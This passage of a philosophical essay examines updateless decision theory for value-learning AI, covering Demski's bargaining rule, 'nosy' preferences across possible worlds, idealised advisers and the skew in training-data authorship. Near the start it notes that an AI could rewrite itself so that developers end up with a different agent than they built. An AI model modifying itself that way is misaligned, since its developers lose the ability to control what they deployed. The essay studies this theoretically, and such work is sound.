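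The argument matters in practice, even though few AIs will meet Omega. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that an AI whose later choices conflict with its earlier plans has an incentive to modify itself, and that doing so is risky. For example, an AI that expected to refuse Omega would have a reason to rewrite itself before the coin toss. Developers who built an ordinary AI might therefore end up with an updateless one.

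### When creators care only about their own world

Learning what people want seems to require the very thing an updateless AI doesn't do, which is to drop the possibilities its evidence excludes. Let π be the AI's policy, P(w) the starting probability of world w, and U_w the utility function of the creators in w. An updateless AI whose goal is to serve its creators, whoever they turn out to be, maximises

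V(π) = Σ_w P(w) · U_w(π).

Every possible set of creators stays in this sum permanently. If a history in which octopuses wrote the corpus has half the starting probability, the octopuses get half the weight, and no discovery about human authors will reduce it.

This turns out to be harmless if each set of creators cares only about what the AI does in their own world and the AI can tell which world it is in. U_w then depends only on π(w), the part of the policy that applies in w:

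V(π) = Σ_w P(w) · U_w(π(w)).

The AI can now maximise each term separately. Within a term, P(w) scales every option's value equally, so it doesn't affect which option is best. In our world the AI does whatever suits its human creators, and it would do so even if our world's prior probability were one in a million.

Abram Demski gives an example of this in *Geometric UDT* (2025; UDT stands for "updateless decision theory"). The developers of a very powerful AI have narrowed human values down to two equally likely possibilities before switching it on. If people value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100. If they value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make. A universe full of the wrong thing is worth nothing. The AI needs three seconds to find out which one people value. Always making rainbows has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 = 50,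 and finding out first has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, so the updateless AI finds out first.

A further condition is that nobody in one world rewards or punishes people there for what the AI does in another. If some Omega in the octopuses' history rewarded them whenever our AI flooded a human town, U_w for the octopuses would depend on what the AI does in our world, and our AI would have a reason to flood the town.

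### Nosy preferences

Creators may also care directly about worlds other than their own. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. Ordinary moral judgments can involve values of this kind. For example, someone might say that flooding the plain would be bad even in a world where a pill had made everyone want it flooded. That person is judging the other world by their own standards, and if they would also prefer that an AI there leave the plain dry, they have a nosy preference.

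Demski argues that a preference about another world can affect the value of things in this one, because one world can contain facts about another. Somebody might run a detailed simulation of how things would have gone, and if mathematical statements are true or false, then mathematics already contains a description of both worlds. Someone has nosy values in this sense if they care about the patterns in Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules) for their own sake, whether or not any computer is running them.

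Let world A be ours and world B be the octopuses'. The AI in A can either (1) drain the whole coast or (2) drain the plain and leave the reef beyond it alone. The creators in B want reefs left alone in every world.

| What the AI does in A | Value to A's creators | Value to B's creators |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1: drain everything | 10 | −30 |
| Option 2: spare the reef | 6 | 0 |

With equal starting probabilities, option 1 scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10 and option 2 scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, so the AI spares the reef. It does this even though it knows that it is in A, that its actual creators will get 6 instead of 10, and that no octopus will ever learn what happened to the reef.

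The result depends on the starting probability of B. Call it p. Option 1 wins if

10(1 − p) − 30p > 6(1 − p),

which is true when p is below 4/34, or about 12 percent. At 10 percent, for example, option 1 scores 6 and option 2 scores 5.4.

In Demski's example the damage is greater. Suppose that people who value puppies want them in both worlds equally, and that people who value rainbows want those in both worlds equally. The scores then change as follows:

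| Policy | People care about their own world only | People care about both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever people there value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whatever people there don't value | 0 | 95 |

The AI now makes rainbows everywhere, even if it is certain that the people around it value puppies. This should worry developers more than the reef example does, because the rival creators are the same humans with different values, rather than octopuses, and before launch nobody knows which values those humans actually have.

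### Demski's bargaining rule

Developers could give nosy values a starting probability of zero. Demski is reluctant to do this, because human values may well be nosy. He proposes instead to treat the hypotheses about people's values as if they were parties to a negotiation, and to settle it by the Nash bargaining solution. This is a standard rule in economics, which starts from what each party would get without a deal and picks the deal that maximises the product of their gains:

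choose the π that maximises Π_i [U_i(π) − U_i(π₀)]

Here U_i(π) is the expected value of the policy if hypothesis i is true, and π₀ is the policy the AI follows if there is no bargain. Demski sets π₀ to the policy of an ordinary AI that updates on its evidence. Such an AI might maximise expected value using its updated probabilities, or pick a hypothesis at random according to those probabilities and act on it. Either way, a hypothesis influences the AI's actions more as the evidence for it grows. The bargain can only improve on π₀, which is meant to guarantee that people do at least as well as they would have with an ordinary AI, whichever hypothesis about them is true.

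In the reef example, an ordinary AI in A would choose option 1. Switching to option 2 would give A's creators 4 less and B's creators 30 more, but B has nothing to offer in return. There is therefore no deal, and the AI drains the coast. A's creators get 10 under this rule, compared with 6 under the sum.

B does have something to offer if its AI faces the same kind of choice, between a harsh option worth 10 to B's creators and −30 to A's, and a mild option worth 6 to B's creators and 0 to A's. Without a deal, both AIs choose the harsh option, and each set of creators gets 10 − 30 = −20.

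| Policy | Total for A's creators | Total for B's creators | Gains over no deal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh in both worlds (no deal) | −20 | −20 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Mild in A, harsh in B | −24 | 10 | −4 and 30 | −120 |
| Harsh in A, mild in B | 10 | −24 | 30 and −4 | −120 |
| Mild in both worlds | 6 | 6 | 26 and 26 | 676 |

The AI is now mild in both worlds, so it spares the reef in A, but only because A's creators also have nosy preferences. If they didn't care what happened in B, nothing there could benefit them, and the AI would keep to option 1.

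The guarantee is therefore weaker than it first appears, because it covers people's total satisfaction by their own standards, including their concern for worlds that don't exist. In the last row of the table, A's creators give up 4 in A in exchange for 30 in B. If A is the only real world, nobody enjoys the 30. A's creators should welcome this trade only if they care that much about what an AI would have done in another history.

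In the puppies and rainbows case, there is nothing to trade. An ordinary AI scores 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis. Making rainbows everywhere would change these scores to 0 and 200, and any mixture that raises one score lowers the other. So the AI finds out what people value and makes that.

Demski points out that his AI still counts as updateless, because a policy that nobody can improve on without making some party worse off is the best policy by ordinary expected value for some set of starting probabilities. He calls these probabilities the "fair prior", in contrast to the "honest prior" that the developers actually believe. In the first version of the reef example, the honest prior gives B a probability of 50 percent, but the AI behaves as if that probability were less than 12 percent.

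Another advantage of the rule over the sum is that it doesn't need a common unit of satisfaction. The −30 in the reef example makes sense only if somebody can measure octopus satisfaction in human units. If the octopuses' numbers were a thousand times larger, the sum would depend almost entirely on the octopuses. Multiplying one party's gains by a thousand multiplies every product by a thousand, so the rule still selects the same policy.

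### Where the bargaining rule breaks down

Some of the rule's faults are easy to repair. A reader of *Geometric UDT* noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number. A policy that made A and B each lose 50 would score 2,500 and beat the good deal, which scores 676. Developers can exclude any policy that makes a party worse off, and the reader agreed that one could assume the problem away.

How developers divide the possibilities into hypotheses also affects the result. If they split B into two nearly identical hypotheses, B's gain enters the product twice. Demski suggests giving each hypothesis a weight that depends on its probability. One way to do this is to raise its gain to the power of that probability. Together, the two halves of B then count as much as B did before the split. The same reader worried that unlikely hypotheses would get too much weight when gains are smaller than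 1, but measuring gains in smaller units can always bring them to at least 1 without changing the best policy.

Even with weights, the AI's response to Omega's offer depends on whether heads and tails are separate hypotheses. If they are, paying loses $100 under the tails hypothesis and gains nothing in return, so the AI refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both sides of the coin, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, so the AI pays. Demski had described the difficulty with separate hypotheses in an earlier essay, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), where he hoped that paying might sometimes form part of a larger bargain.

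Demski himself emphasises the problem of enemies, which are two hypotheses with exactly opposite values. Any gain under one is an equal loss under the other, so in any acceptable deal both gains are zero, and so is the whole product. A single pair of enemies therefore leaves the AI with no reason to prefer the good deal between A and B to no deal at all. If the AI's hypotheses come from machine learning, they may be so varied that every one has its opposite, and then no policy improves on any other under every hypothesis.

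Demski suggests that the bargain might need agreement only from a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human values. That would work if someone could choose such a coalition, but they would be deciding in advance which values the AI may ignore. The rule also relies on ordinary value learning working well, since what happens without a deal depends on it. If the AI would serve Ben instead of Ana without a deal, Ana's wishes get very little protection in the negotiation.

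### Whether making rainbows was a mistake

One reader questioned whether there was a problem to solve. If people don't mind which world the rainbows or puppies are in, the reader argued, the AI doesn't need to find out which world it is in and should make whichever takes fewer resources. The reader suspected that this seems wrong because people want the AI to follow some good process for finding out what is right, and aren't uncertain between two fixed goals. On this view, a properly built AI would follow that process.

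Demski replied that the right choice depends on what the 50 percent stands for. If people's preferences really are half for rainbows and half for puppies, rainbows everywhere is the right choice. But if people have definite values that they can't yet state, he wanted a guarantee that the AI would do well by those values, whatever they are. He said geometric UDT is better by people's true values in either case.

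The numbers only partly support this. If people value puppies, his rule gives them 90 and the sum gives them nothing. If they value rainbows in both worlds, his rule gives them 100 and the sum gives them 200. The rainbow-lovers do equally well under both rules only if one ignores the second world, which means setting aside the nosy preferences that caused the trouble. Demski seemed to concede the point in a draft attached to one of his replies, where he wrote that the argument for tying the AI's values to ours assumes that our values aren't nosy.

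His rule does have a much better worst case, 90 instead of 0. Developers who fear a catastrophe more than they value an extra 100 have a good reason to choose it, but they would no longer be maximising expected value by their own probabilities.

### Keeping the AI's preferences local

Another reader proposed what they considered an easy fix. They argued that the developers were wrong to tell the AI to satisfy the values it discovers *globally*, across all possible worlds, and should have told it to satisfy them *locally*, so that its actions match the values it observes where it is. In the reef example, the AI would count only what A's creators want done in A and what B's creators want done in B. Option 1 then scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and option 2 scores 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the AI chooses option 1, whatever the starting probability of B.

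This approach applies indexical reference to the AI's concerns as well as to its creators. It is much simpler than bargaining, it needs no list of hypotheses, and enemies can't block it.

Demski's objection to giving nosy values zero probability applies here too. If A's creators care about what happens in B, an AI with local preferences ignores part of what they want. In the symmetrical case, the AI would be harsh in both worlds. Counting their preferences about both worlds, each set of creators would value that at −20, compared with 6 for the mild policy. So the fix is good to the extent that people don't care what happens in other possible worlds, or wouldn't mind an AI that disregards those preferences.

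It may also leave a gap because, as Demski points out, worlds can affect one another even if nobody has nosy values. A powerful being in the puppy world might simulate the rainbow world, and create or destroy puppies depending on what the AI does there. If "local" means that the AI counts only results in each world, the AI in the rainbow world would still have a reason to please that being. The reader's wording is stricter because it requires the AI's outputs to match the values the AI observes, so it might close the gap.

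### Commitments nobody was in a position to make

The case for counting other worlds' creators is based on consistency. Before learning whether they would be human or octopus, someone who thought the two equally likely would want an AI in A to spare the reef, since that policy scores 3 and the other −10. If it is right to pay Omega because you would have agreed to it before the toss, it seems right to spare the reef for the same reason.

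But you existed before Omega's toss and didn't know how the coin would land, whereas no human developer was ever unsure whether they were an octopus. A participant in the discussion of *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggested a rule that illustrates the difference, "do what my creator would want me to do". The AI imagines that its creator had enough time to write a giant table with the best output for every possible input, and looks up its own situation in the table. This AI pays Omega, because a policy of paying was a good bet when the creator wrote the code. A creator who already knew that humans had written the corpus would enter option 1 for world A, unless the creator cared about octopuses.

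An imaginary critic in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* similarly says that an AI should start from exactly our own beliefs. If it starts with less information than we have, it will make sacrifices for worlds we don't believe in, and if it starts with more, it may refuse bargains that we would endorse. If the AI starts from our beliefs, it gives the octopuses a probability far below 12 percent, and the reef is no longer a problem.

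This doesn't help with puppies and rainbows, because the developers really are unsure what humans value. Demski's answer to the critic is more useful there. Suppose the developers know the correct utility function but can't tell which of two sets of probabilities represents human beliefs, and the AI could find out. If it instead made updateless choices with half its weight on each set, the result might be catastrophic according to the correct one. The critic agrees that the AI should update on which set is correct. The same seems true of values, since people who build an AI to discover what they want presumably don't want it to keep hedging once it finds out.

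### Gains from cooperation

The other argument for counting distant creators is that everybody might gain from it. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike must each choose, without talking to one another, either to give every other player $2 or to take $5 for themselves. A player is better off taking the $5 whatever the others do. But if they all take it, each gets $5, and if they all give, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. Since they think alike, a player who decides to give has good evidence that the others will too.

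Oesterheld applies this to a universe so large that it contains many civilisations that can never contact one another. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little suffering is left to reduce, and might have to choose between reducing it by one more unit and doing something worth 100 units to distant people with other values. Elsewhere, someone who cares mainly about art and interesting lives might be able to relieve a great deal of suffering with little effort. If the two reason alike, both do better when each helps the other. Oesterheld argues that all such agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights that give everyone equal gains.

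The symmetrical reef example has this structure. If A and B both exist, each AI does better by being harsh whatever the other does, but each set of creators gets −20 if both AIs are harsh and 6 if both are mild. Oesterheld's reasoning goes further than Demski's rule. He thinks we should help cooperative agents who can't help us, because our decision may be linked to the decisions of others who can. That could favour sparing the reef even when B has nothing to offer.

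The argument is about people who exist somewhere, so it gives no direct reason to help creators who exist nowhere, whose moral standing is a separate question. It also works only for creators with nosy preferences, since, as Oesterheld notes, we can't benefit agents who don't care about our part of the universe. And the AI would need to know roughly what those creators want. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about this, for example from how evolution shapes values, but acknowledges that comparing utilities between agents is hard. The exchange looks easy with his own numbers, 1 unit against 100. In the reef example, it is 4 units against an uncertain 30, and mistakes about distant values could easily cancel the gains.

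Developers can also get these benefits without writing distant creators into the AI's goal. If A's creators care about B, an AI that serves only A's creators has a reason to cooperate on their behalf, as long as it understands how its decisions relate to those of similar AIs. Oesterheld suggests that making sure future AIs reason correctly about such decisions may be the most important practical step. An AI that cooperates for this reason can stop if it learns that there is nobody to cooperate with, while an AI whose goal includes B's creators will keep making sacrifices for them.

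### Local values and arbitrary probabilities

Many human values seem to be indexical. Ana wants her own children to be safe and cares little about the children she would have had in another history. She will probably refuse to pay Omega after seeing tails. She would have planned a different choice before the toss, but refusing isn't obviously a mistake by her present standards. Her indifference to other worlds doesn't protect her from an AI that maximises V(π), because if the octopuses' preferences are nosy, they count against her in the sum whether or not hers are. The sum is a poor description of what someone with Ana's values wants an AI to do.

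The starting probabilities are another weakness. Under a simplicity prior, the AI spares the reef if A and B have descriptions of equal length. If B's description is three bits longer, B's probability is 1/9, or about 11 percent, and the AI drains the reef. As with the two models of Ana, the choice of programming language could easily change the outcome.

A broad set of starting possibilities will also include some strange creators. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an AI that initially assigns a 50 percent probability to being in Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to behave like ordinary, updating agents. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, the AI will refuse Omega's offer on Earth, even though the lizards don't exist. Other imaginary beings could reward other behavior, and an AI that takes all of them seriously may never learn to act sensibly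 in the world it is in.

Demski illustrates the problem with this using an Omega who returns every week to ask for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. Updateless reasoning implies that if it was right to pay the first time, it is right to pay every time. Many people who would pay once will feel foolish by the hundredth week. Defenders of updateless choice can reply that anyone who stops paying has an incentive to rebuild themselves as someone who doesn't stop. Demski answers that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would want to stay as it is, and that an agent with very broad starting probabilities might well see that those probabilities prevent it from learning.

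Several researchers have looked for a compromise. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider an AI that commits to a policy early and later becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of. They propose that it should revise its starting probabilities to include the new possibility, then reassess its commitments. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the people behind the original proposal adds that philosophical reflection on how to set the probabilities could also justify a revision. An AI could then correct the probability it gives to octopuses or lizards if it came to see that the original figure was arbitrary, though somebody would still have to say what makes one figure better than another.

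Demski also describes a condition called Eventual Learning. An AI that meets it makes updateless choices from a starting point that slowly moves forward, so it eventually accepts each fact it has learned. It would pay Omega for a while and then stop. In the reef example, it might spare the reef for some years before draining it. Demski uses the condition to show how updateless choice can conflict with learning, and says he isn't necessarily recommending it.

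## Weighing the moral claims of actual and hypothetical people

Developers can use decision theory to work out how an AI would divide its help between its actual creators and those it would have had in other possible worlds, but not to determine who deserves that help. If the AI ignores Ana, she is worse off, but nobody is worse off if it ignores the octopuses who might have written the corpus, because they don't exist.

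Some of the moral arguments are about the base (whose preferences count) and others are about the conditions (the circumstances in which those people form their preferences), and the two are easy to confuse. For example, the reasons for letting Ana think longer before the AI acts on her wishes are not reasons for consulting somebody else.

### What actual people can claim

An AI can harm the people who wrote its training data. *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (Precel, McDonald and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this happens. Companies use writers' work without asking or paying, so the writers lose money and can't choose which systems their work supports. The resulting models may then do the same kind of work more cheaply, so the writers also lose future jobs. A retired novelist could suffer the first harm without the second.

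Actual people can also object and hold someone to account. Precel and colleagues report that authors have sued AI companies, and that the operators of most prominent news websites now instruct the companies' software not to collect their pages. Descendants can sometimes pursue a claim after a person dies, but a hypothetical author has no descendants to do this. Henrietta Lacks's cells contributed to many medical advances without her knowledge, and her descendants recently reached a settlement with a biotechnology company.

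These are reasons to prefer an actual base, but a right to refuse the use of one's letters is different from a right to have an AI follow one's wishes. Suppose Ana withdraws her letters from the corpus. If the developers have defined the base as "whoever wrote the data", her refusal also removes her from the base, and she loses her say even though she still lives on the plain that the AI may flood.

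Consent also matters in choosing the conditions under which a hypothetical author forms her preferences. Ana can agree today that the AI should follow what she would want after a year of study. If she refuses, the developers can't justify overriding her by saying that a better-informed Ana would have agreed. A surgeon who operated on a protesting patient couldn't use that justification either. People do accept it when a patient is unconscious and can't be asked, so it may be acceptable for dead authors.

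### Whether someone who will never exist can have a claim

Roberts and Wasserman, in *Harming Future Persons*, observe that few of us think we can wrong people by never bringing them into existence, though many think it can be wrong to bring someone into a truly awful life. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, illustrates this with two buttons. One would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness. If nobody presses it, Eve will never exist, and Pummer says there can be no "ghostly" complaints. The other would create Zeke, whose life would be miserable. If somebody presses that one, Zeke will exist and have a complaint, so anyone deciding whether to press it should consider his welfare.

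The philosopher R. M. Hare defended a more generous view in *Abortion and the Golden Rule* (1975). He argued that most of us are glad our parents had us, and that we should do for others what we are glad someone did for us. If he is right, Eve has some claim to be created, but it doesn't follow that she has a claim to direct an AI.

Moral actualism, at the other extreme, is the view that only effects on actual people make an act right or wrong. Suppose an AI could found a settlement on poisoned land, which would slightly benefit the town but give the settlers miserable lives. If the AI never founds it, the settlers never exist, their misery doesn't count, and founding it would have been permissible. If the AI does found it, their misery counts and the act was wrong. So the act is permissible only if nobody performs it. Caspar Hare argues in *Voices from another world* (2007) that actualism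 has implausible results of this kind.

In *What is Moral Actualism*, Bax defends a version of actualism that judges each act by its effects on the people who would exist if it were performed. On this version, founding the settlement is wrong whether or not the AI does it. But if the AI had to found one of two such settlements, each with different settlers, either choice would be worse for the people it created, so the AI would act wrongly whichever it chose. Gustafsson (2024) also objects to counting only the actual population, presenting a case in which a utilitarian who does so must make choices that are worse for everyone whose interests matter.

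Eve, Zeke and the settlers could all exist, depending on what somebody chooses, but most hypothetical authors could not. Nothing anyone does now will bring about a past in which octopuses wrote the corpus, for example. The web essay *Mistakes with nonexistent people* criticises common arguments for ignoring people who could exist, but holds that people who won't exist under any of our choices don't matter. So even someone who rejects actualism because of Zeke has no reason to include the octopuses in the base.

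An imagined person might, however, become real. If an AI ran Christiano's human model in enough detail to produce a conscious mind, spending two centuries alone in a virtual room would harm that mind. It would have a claim to decent treatment, though not obviously a claim to decide what happens to everyone else. The AI's choices will also affect who is born in the next century. Those people will have claims because the AI affects them, whether or not they write anything.

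A hypothetical person with no moral claims may still be useful to developers. To treat actual people fairly, courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done, though they owe that imaginary person nothing. A hypothetical author could serve a similar purpose, but then the argument for following that author's preferences has to be that doing so is better for people who exist.

### What a person owes a better-informed self

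The best-known arguments for consulting a hypothetical person involve a hypothetical version of an actual person. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of his own body and situation and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so Railton concludes that clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

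Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want *for Lonnie*, which may differ from what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself. Lonnie-Plus already knows everything, so he has no use for a book about dehydration, but he might want Lonnie to read one. The theory therefore changes the conditions but keeps the base, since it still concerns Lonnie's good.

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that one adviser could know everything relevant. To compare the lives open to Ana, her adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside, and a description may not be enough. Suppose one is a traditional Amish life, in which she never learns much about the alternatives. An adviser who remembers living several other lives can't experience that life as Ana would. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel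 sees no reason to expect this to produce a sane, unified viewpoint. He also worries that such an adviser might see an ordinary life as we might see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati bases her objection, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), on the fact that people's characters affect how they experience a life. A shy Ana and a bold Ana would learn different things from a year in politics. If the adviser keeps Ana's present character, she can't properly appreciate some lives. If she takes on whatever character each life requires, it is unclear which character she should have when she gives her advice, and why Ana should accept that advice.

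Both objections are about the conditions under which a person is idealised. They count against developers who plan to idealise Ana without limit, but they don't show that someone else should take her place. An invented adviser would find it just as hard to understand every life, and would have less connection to Ana. The objections are also much weaker against small improvements like Lonnie's, since he only needs to know that he is dehydrated.

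### Ghost selves and ghost civilisations

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable for a person if and because an idealised version of that person would value it. That view had been roughly his own best guess about ethics. To show how strange the idealised version might be, he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with so much information that his brain is the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. He can't explain their appeal to ordinary Joe, though he says it is a bit like happiness. When Joe considers making a world of happy puppies instead, galaxy Joe tells him it would be a terrible mistake.

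Joe can't check this against his true values, because on this view his true values are whatever his idealised self ends up with. So the answer depends on which changes count as idealising him and which count as damage. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that has no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may be right to avoid the novel, even though they would be glad to have read it once they had.

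Carlsmith finds no satisfactory way to choose the procedure. Full information may not settle the choice, because people may reach different conclusions if they learn the same facts in a different order, and the facts don't determine how to balance one value against another. A person's present opinions about how to reflect can also conflict or be mistaken, and some people would choose a procedure that left them ignorant forever. Asking what procedure the idealised person would choose doesn't help either, because someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith can also improve on any procedure he considers by imagining one with more copies of himself and more years of thought.

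Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines a similar problem from the adviser's side. Humans serve ants, and a council decides what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It concludes that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop quickly, and engineers build the spaceships. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has a meaningful answer, because ants who could understand the choice would have to be very different from ants. If the council decided to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting mostly on its own view of what is good for them. The ants are actual, so Conitzer's doubt is about the hypothetical condition that they understand what humans understand.

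Carlsmith still sees some use in imagining better selves. He often imagines a ghost version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time, has unlimited patience, and can replay history with changes. He trusts it partly because it is alone and not much cleverer than he is, and he would be inclined to listen if it said "don't".

He then lets the ghost copy itself, use any technology, talk to actual and possible people, and create new ones, until there is a ghost civilisation that can report what it values. He would defer to it readily at first, but as its members became harder to understand, he would lose confidence in them. (If the new people help to write the report, the base has changed as well as the conditions, although the thought experiment began with one man.)

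Carlsmith treats the ghosts as possible advisers whom he can choose whether to follow. A friend of his was distressed that the friend's idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self, since what the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact to respond to. On this view, an actual person owes a hypothetical self no more than consideration. One reader pointed out that nobody chooses among ghosts from a neutral position, because a person's character affects which ones seem trustworthy.

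Christiano, whose own 2012 proposal relies on an imagined process of reflection, agreed in the comments that "what an idealised version of me would judge good" doesn't really work as a definition of good. But he thought it was an important rule of thumb for people too busy preventing a catastrophe or competing with one another to work out what is good. They could defer to a version of themselves without those pressures, who could then choose the next small improvement, and so on. A few steps would remove the obvious problems and leave the hard questions.

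Christiano added that even the early steps involve value judgments, particularly for groups, because those steps can change the balance of power. Suppose the townspeople agree to spend a year thinking about the coast before they vote. If only those with savings can take the time off, the year will favour them, even though everyone agreed to it.

One argument for deferring to reflection is that you gain if all good ways of reflecting lead to the same values and lose nothing if they don't. Another reader replied that this is true only for people who don't yet know what they value, since someone with firm convictions could lose something worth fighting for.

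Carlsmith can reject his ghosts at any time, but Ana loses that option if developers have already told an AI to obey a hypothetical version of her. Developers could keep something like Carlsmith's arrangement by having the AI show Ana what she would probably want after reflection, explain why, and let her decide. She could then reject good advice. A slaveholder with the same veto would have kept his slaves, so the veto can't cover what the AI does to other people.

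### Authors as an uneven sample

The best moral case for following hypothetical authors is that the actual ones are an accidental sample of humanity. People who have schooling and free time and speak a widely used language write much more than others, and more of their work reaches the companies that train AI. A developer might therefore prefer the corpus that a representative sample of humanity would have written.

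Precel and colleagues measured one case of over-representation. They studied five parts of the Pile, a public collection of training text, in which they could identify authors. These parts make up 49 percent of the collection. They counted how many authors had one of 35 surnames that are common among American Jews and rare among other people, counting each author once per document. Demographers have relied on this list of surnames since the 1940s.

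In Books3, a collection of books, 0.98 percent of these entries had one of the surnames. Earlier research suggested that 80 to 90 percent of people with the surnames are Jewish, and the study estimated that Jews who have them make up 9.15 to 11.18 percent of American Jews. The share of American Jewish authors in Books3 is therefore between

0.98% × 0.80 / 0.1118 = 7.01%

and

0.98% × 0.90 / 0.0915 = 9.64%.

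American Jews are 1.8 to 2.4 percent of the US population, so they appear 2.92 to 5.36 times as often as expected from their population share. For collections with many foreign authors, the researchers reduced the expected share to match the proportion of American work.

| Part of the Pile | Estimated share | Expected share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 1.39–1.91% | 0.5–0.7% | 2.02–3.71 |
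| Books (Books3) | 7.01–9.64% | 1.8–2.4% | 2.92–5.36 |
| Scientific preprints | 2.01–2.77% | 0.5–0.7% | 3.07–5.63 |
| Computer code (GitHub) | 2.08–2.86% | 0.4–0.6% | 3.53–6.46 |
| Court opinions (FreeLaw) | 6.65–9.14% | 1.8–2.4% | 2.77–5.08 |

The ranges come from varying the assumptions and are not margins of error. The method also assumes that Jews with these surnames are as likely to write such documents as Jews without them. The study leaves out pages collected from the general web, which don't reliably name their authors. So the evidence for over-representation is stronger than the evidence for its exact size, and it covers only these kinds of writing. Precel and colleagues think education is probably one cause and expect similar results for Asian Americans and Hindu Americans.

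They present the finding as evidence of harm, because a group that wrote more of the data bears more of the loss when companies use it without consent. Someone designing an AI to follow its authors would worry instead that people who write more would get more say. The figures count surnames, so they don't show what the authors want, and there is no reason to expect the authors to agree with one another. But the figures do show that giving every document equal weight is very different from giving every person equal weight.

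### Correcting the sample

Developers can correct much of this without inventing anyone. Suppose a town consists of 50 percent householders, 40 percent tenants and 10 percent seasonal workers. The newspaper has 1,000 letters, 900 from householders and 100 from tenants. The developers can weight each letter by its group's share of the town divided by its share of the letters:

householders: 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56

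tenants: 0.4 / 0.1 = 4

Each tenant's letter now counts about seven times as much as a householder's, but everyone in the base remains an actual person. The result may still be inaccurate, because tenants who write to newspapers may not be typical tenants, and giving their letters more weight also magnifies whatever is unusual about them.

Weighting the letters differently can't help the seasonal workers, because they wrote none. The developers could ask them, or work out what letters they would have written. Imagining letters from the actual workers makes only the conditions hypothetical, while inventing a typical worker makes the person hypothetical too.

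"The corpus that a representative humanity would have written" leaves open whether an AI should follow actual or hypothetical people. Creating such a corpus would also require more than changing each group's share of the existing text. For everyone to write equally, a shepherd who can't read would need schooling and free evenings, and after that he might not want to be a shepherd. A developer who only meant to fix the sample would then be following people in quite different circumstances, and would need some reason to think their wishes are a better guide than those of actual people.

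Some critics argue that the usual way to fill such gaps makes things worse. When a model has little text from a group, it relies on the dominant patterns in the rest of its data. If householders wrote most of the sentences about seasonal workers, the model may give its imaginary worker the preferences householders think such workers have. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) reports evidence of this kind of problem from studies with four language models and 3,200 human participants, covering 16 demographic identities. The models could misrepresent the groups and flatten them, making their members seem more alike than they are. The paper adds that telling a model to answer as a member of a group can treat that identity as if it determined what a person thinks.

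Deliberate correction can also replace one distortion with another that the developers prefer. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of America's founding fathers as black men after its developers had tried to make its pictures of people more varied.

This objection is strongest when the missing people are alive, because the developers could have asked them. Most people who have ever lived are dead and left no writing, so a model of what a medieval shepherd wanted may be the best evidence available. The developers can still treat the model as a guess about actual shepherds, which later discoveries could correct.

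### Whether writing the data earns a say

Even a corrected sample of authors includes only authors, and other people may have a better claim to direct the AI. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a system that maximises the time people spend on a social network. He discovers that it is making politics more polarised and carries on. The system is directly aligned because it does what Mark wants, but it is not socially aligned because it harms society. If the polarisation had dismayed Mark, the system would have failed at direct alignment too.

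The distinction between actual and hypothetical people is about whose preferences count. Korinek and Balwit treat the conditions on those preferences separately when they note that one can align an AI with a person's instructions, intentions or informed preferences, among other things.

They use "operator" to cover whoever creates, operates and controls the AI, and they don't treat the people who wrote its training data as a separate group. Writing the data doesn't by itself make an author count. She counts under direct alignment only if she also operates the AI, and under social alignment if the AI affects her, for example by reducing her income.

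Contributing to something doesn't usually give a person control over its purpose. So even though an AI wouldn't work without the people who wrote its training data, it doesn't follow that the AI should act on their preferences. A stonemason who helps build a courthouse deserves his wages, but he doesn't get to decide the cases. If someone took his stone without paying, he deserves compensation, and perhaps the stone back. Precel and colleagues discuss similar remedies for training data, such as sharing profits with the people who wrote it or training only on work whose owners agree, and neither would require an AI to adopt the writers' goals.

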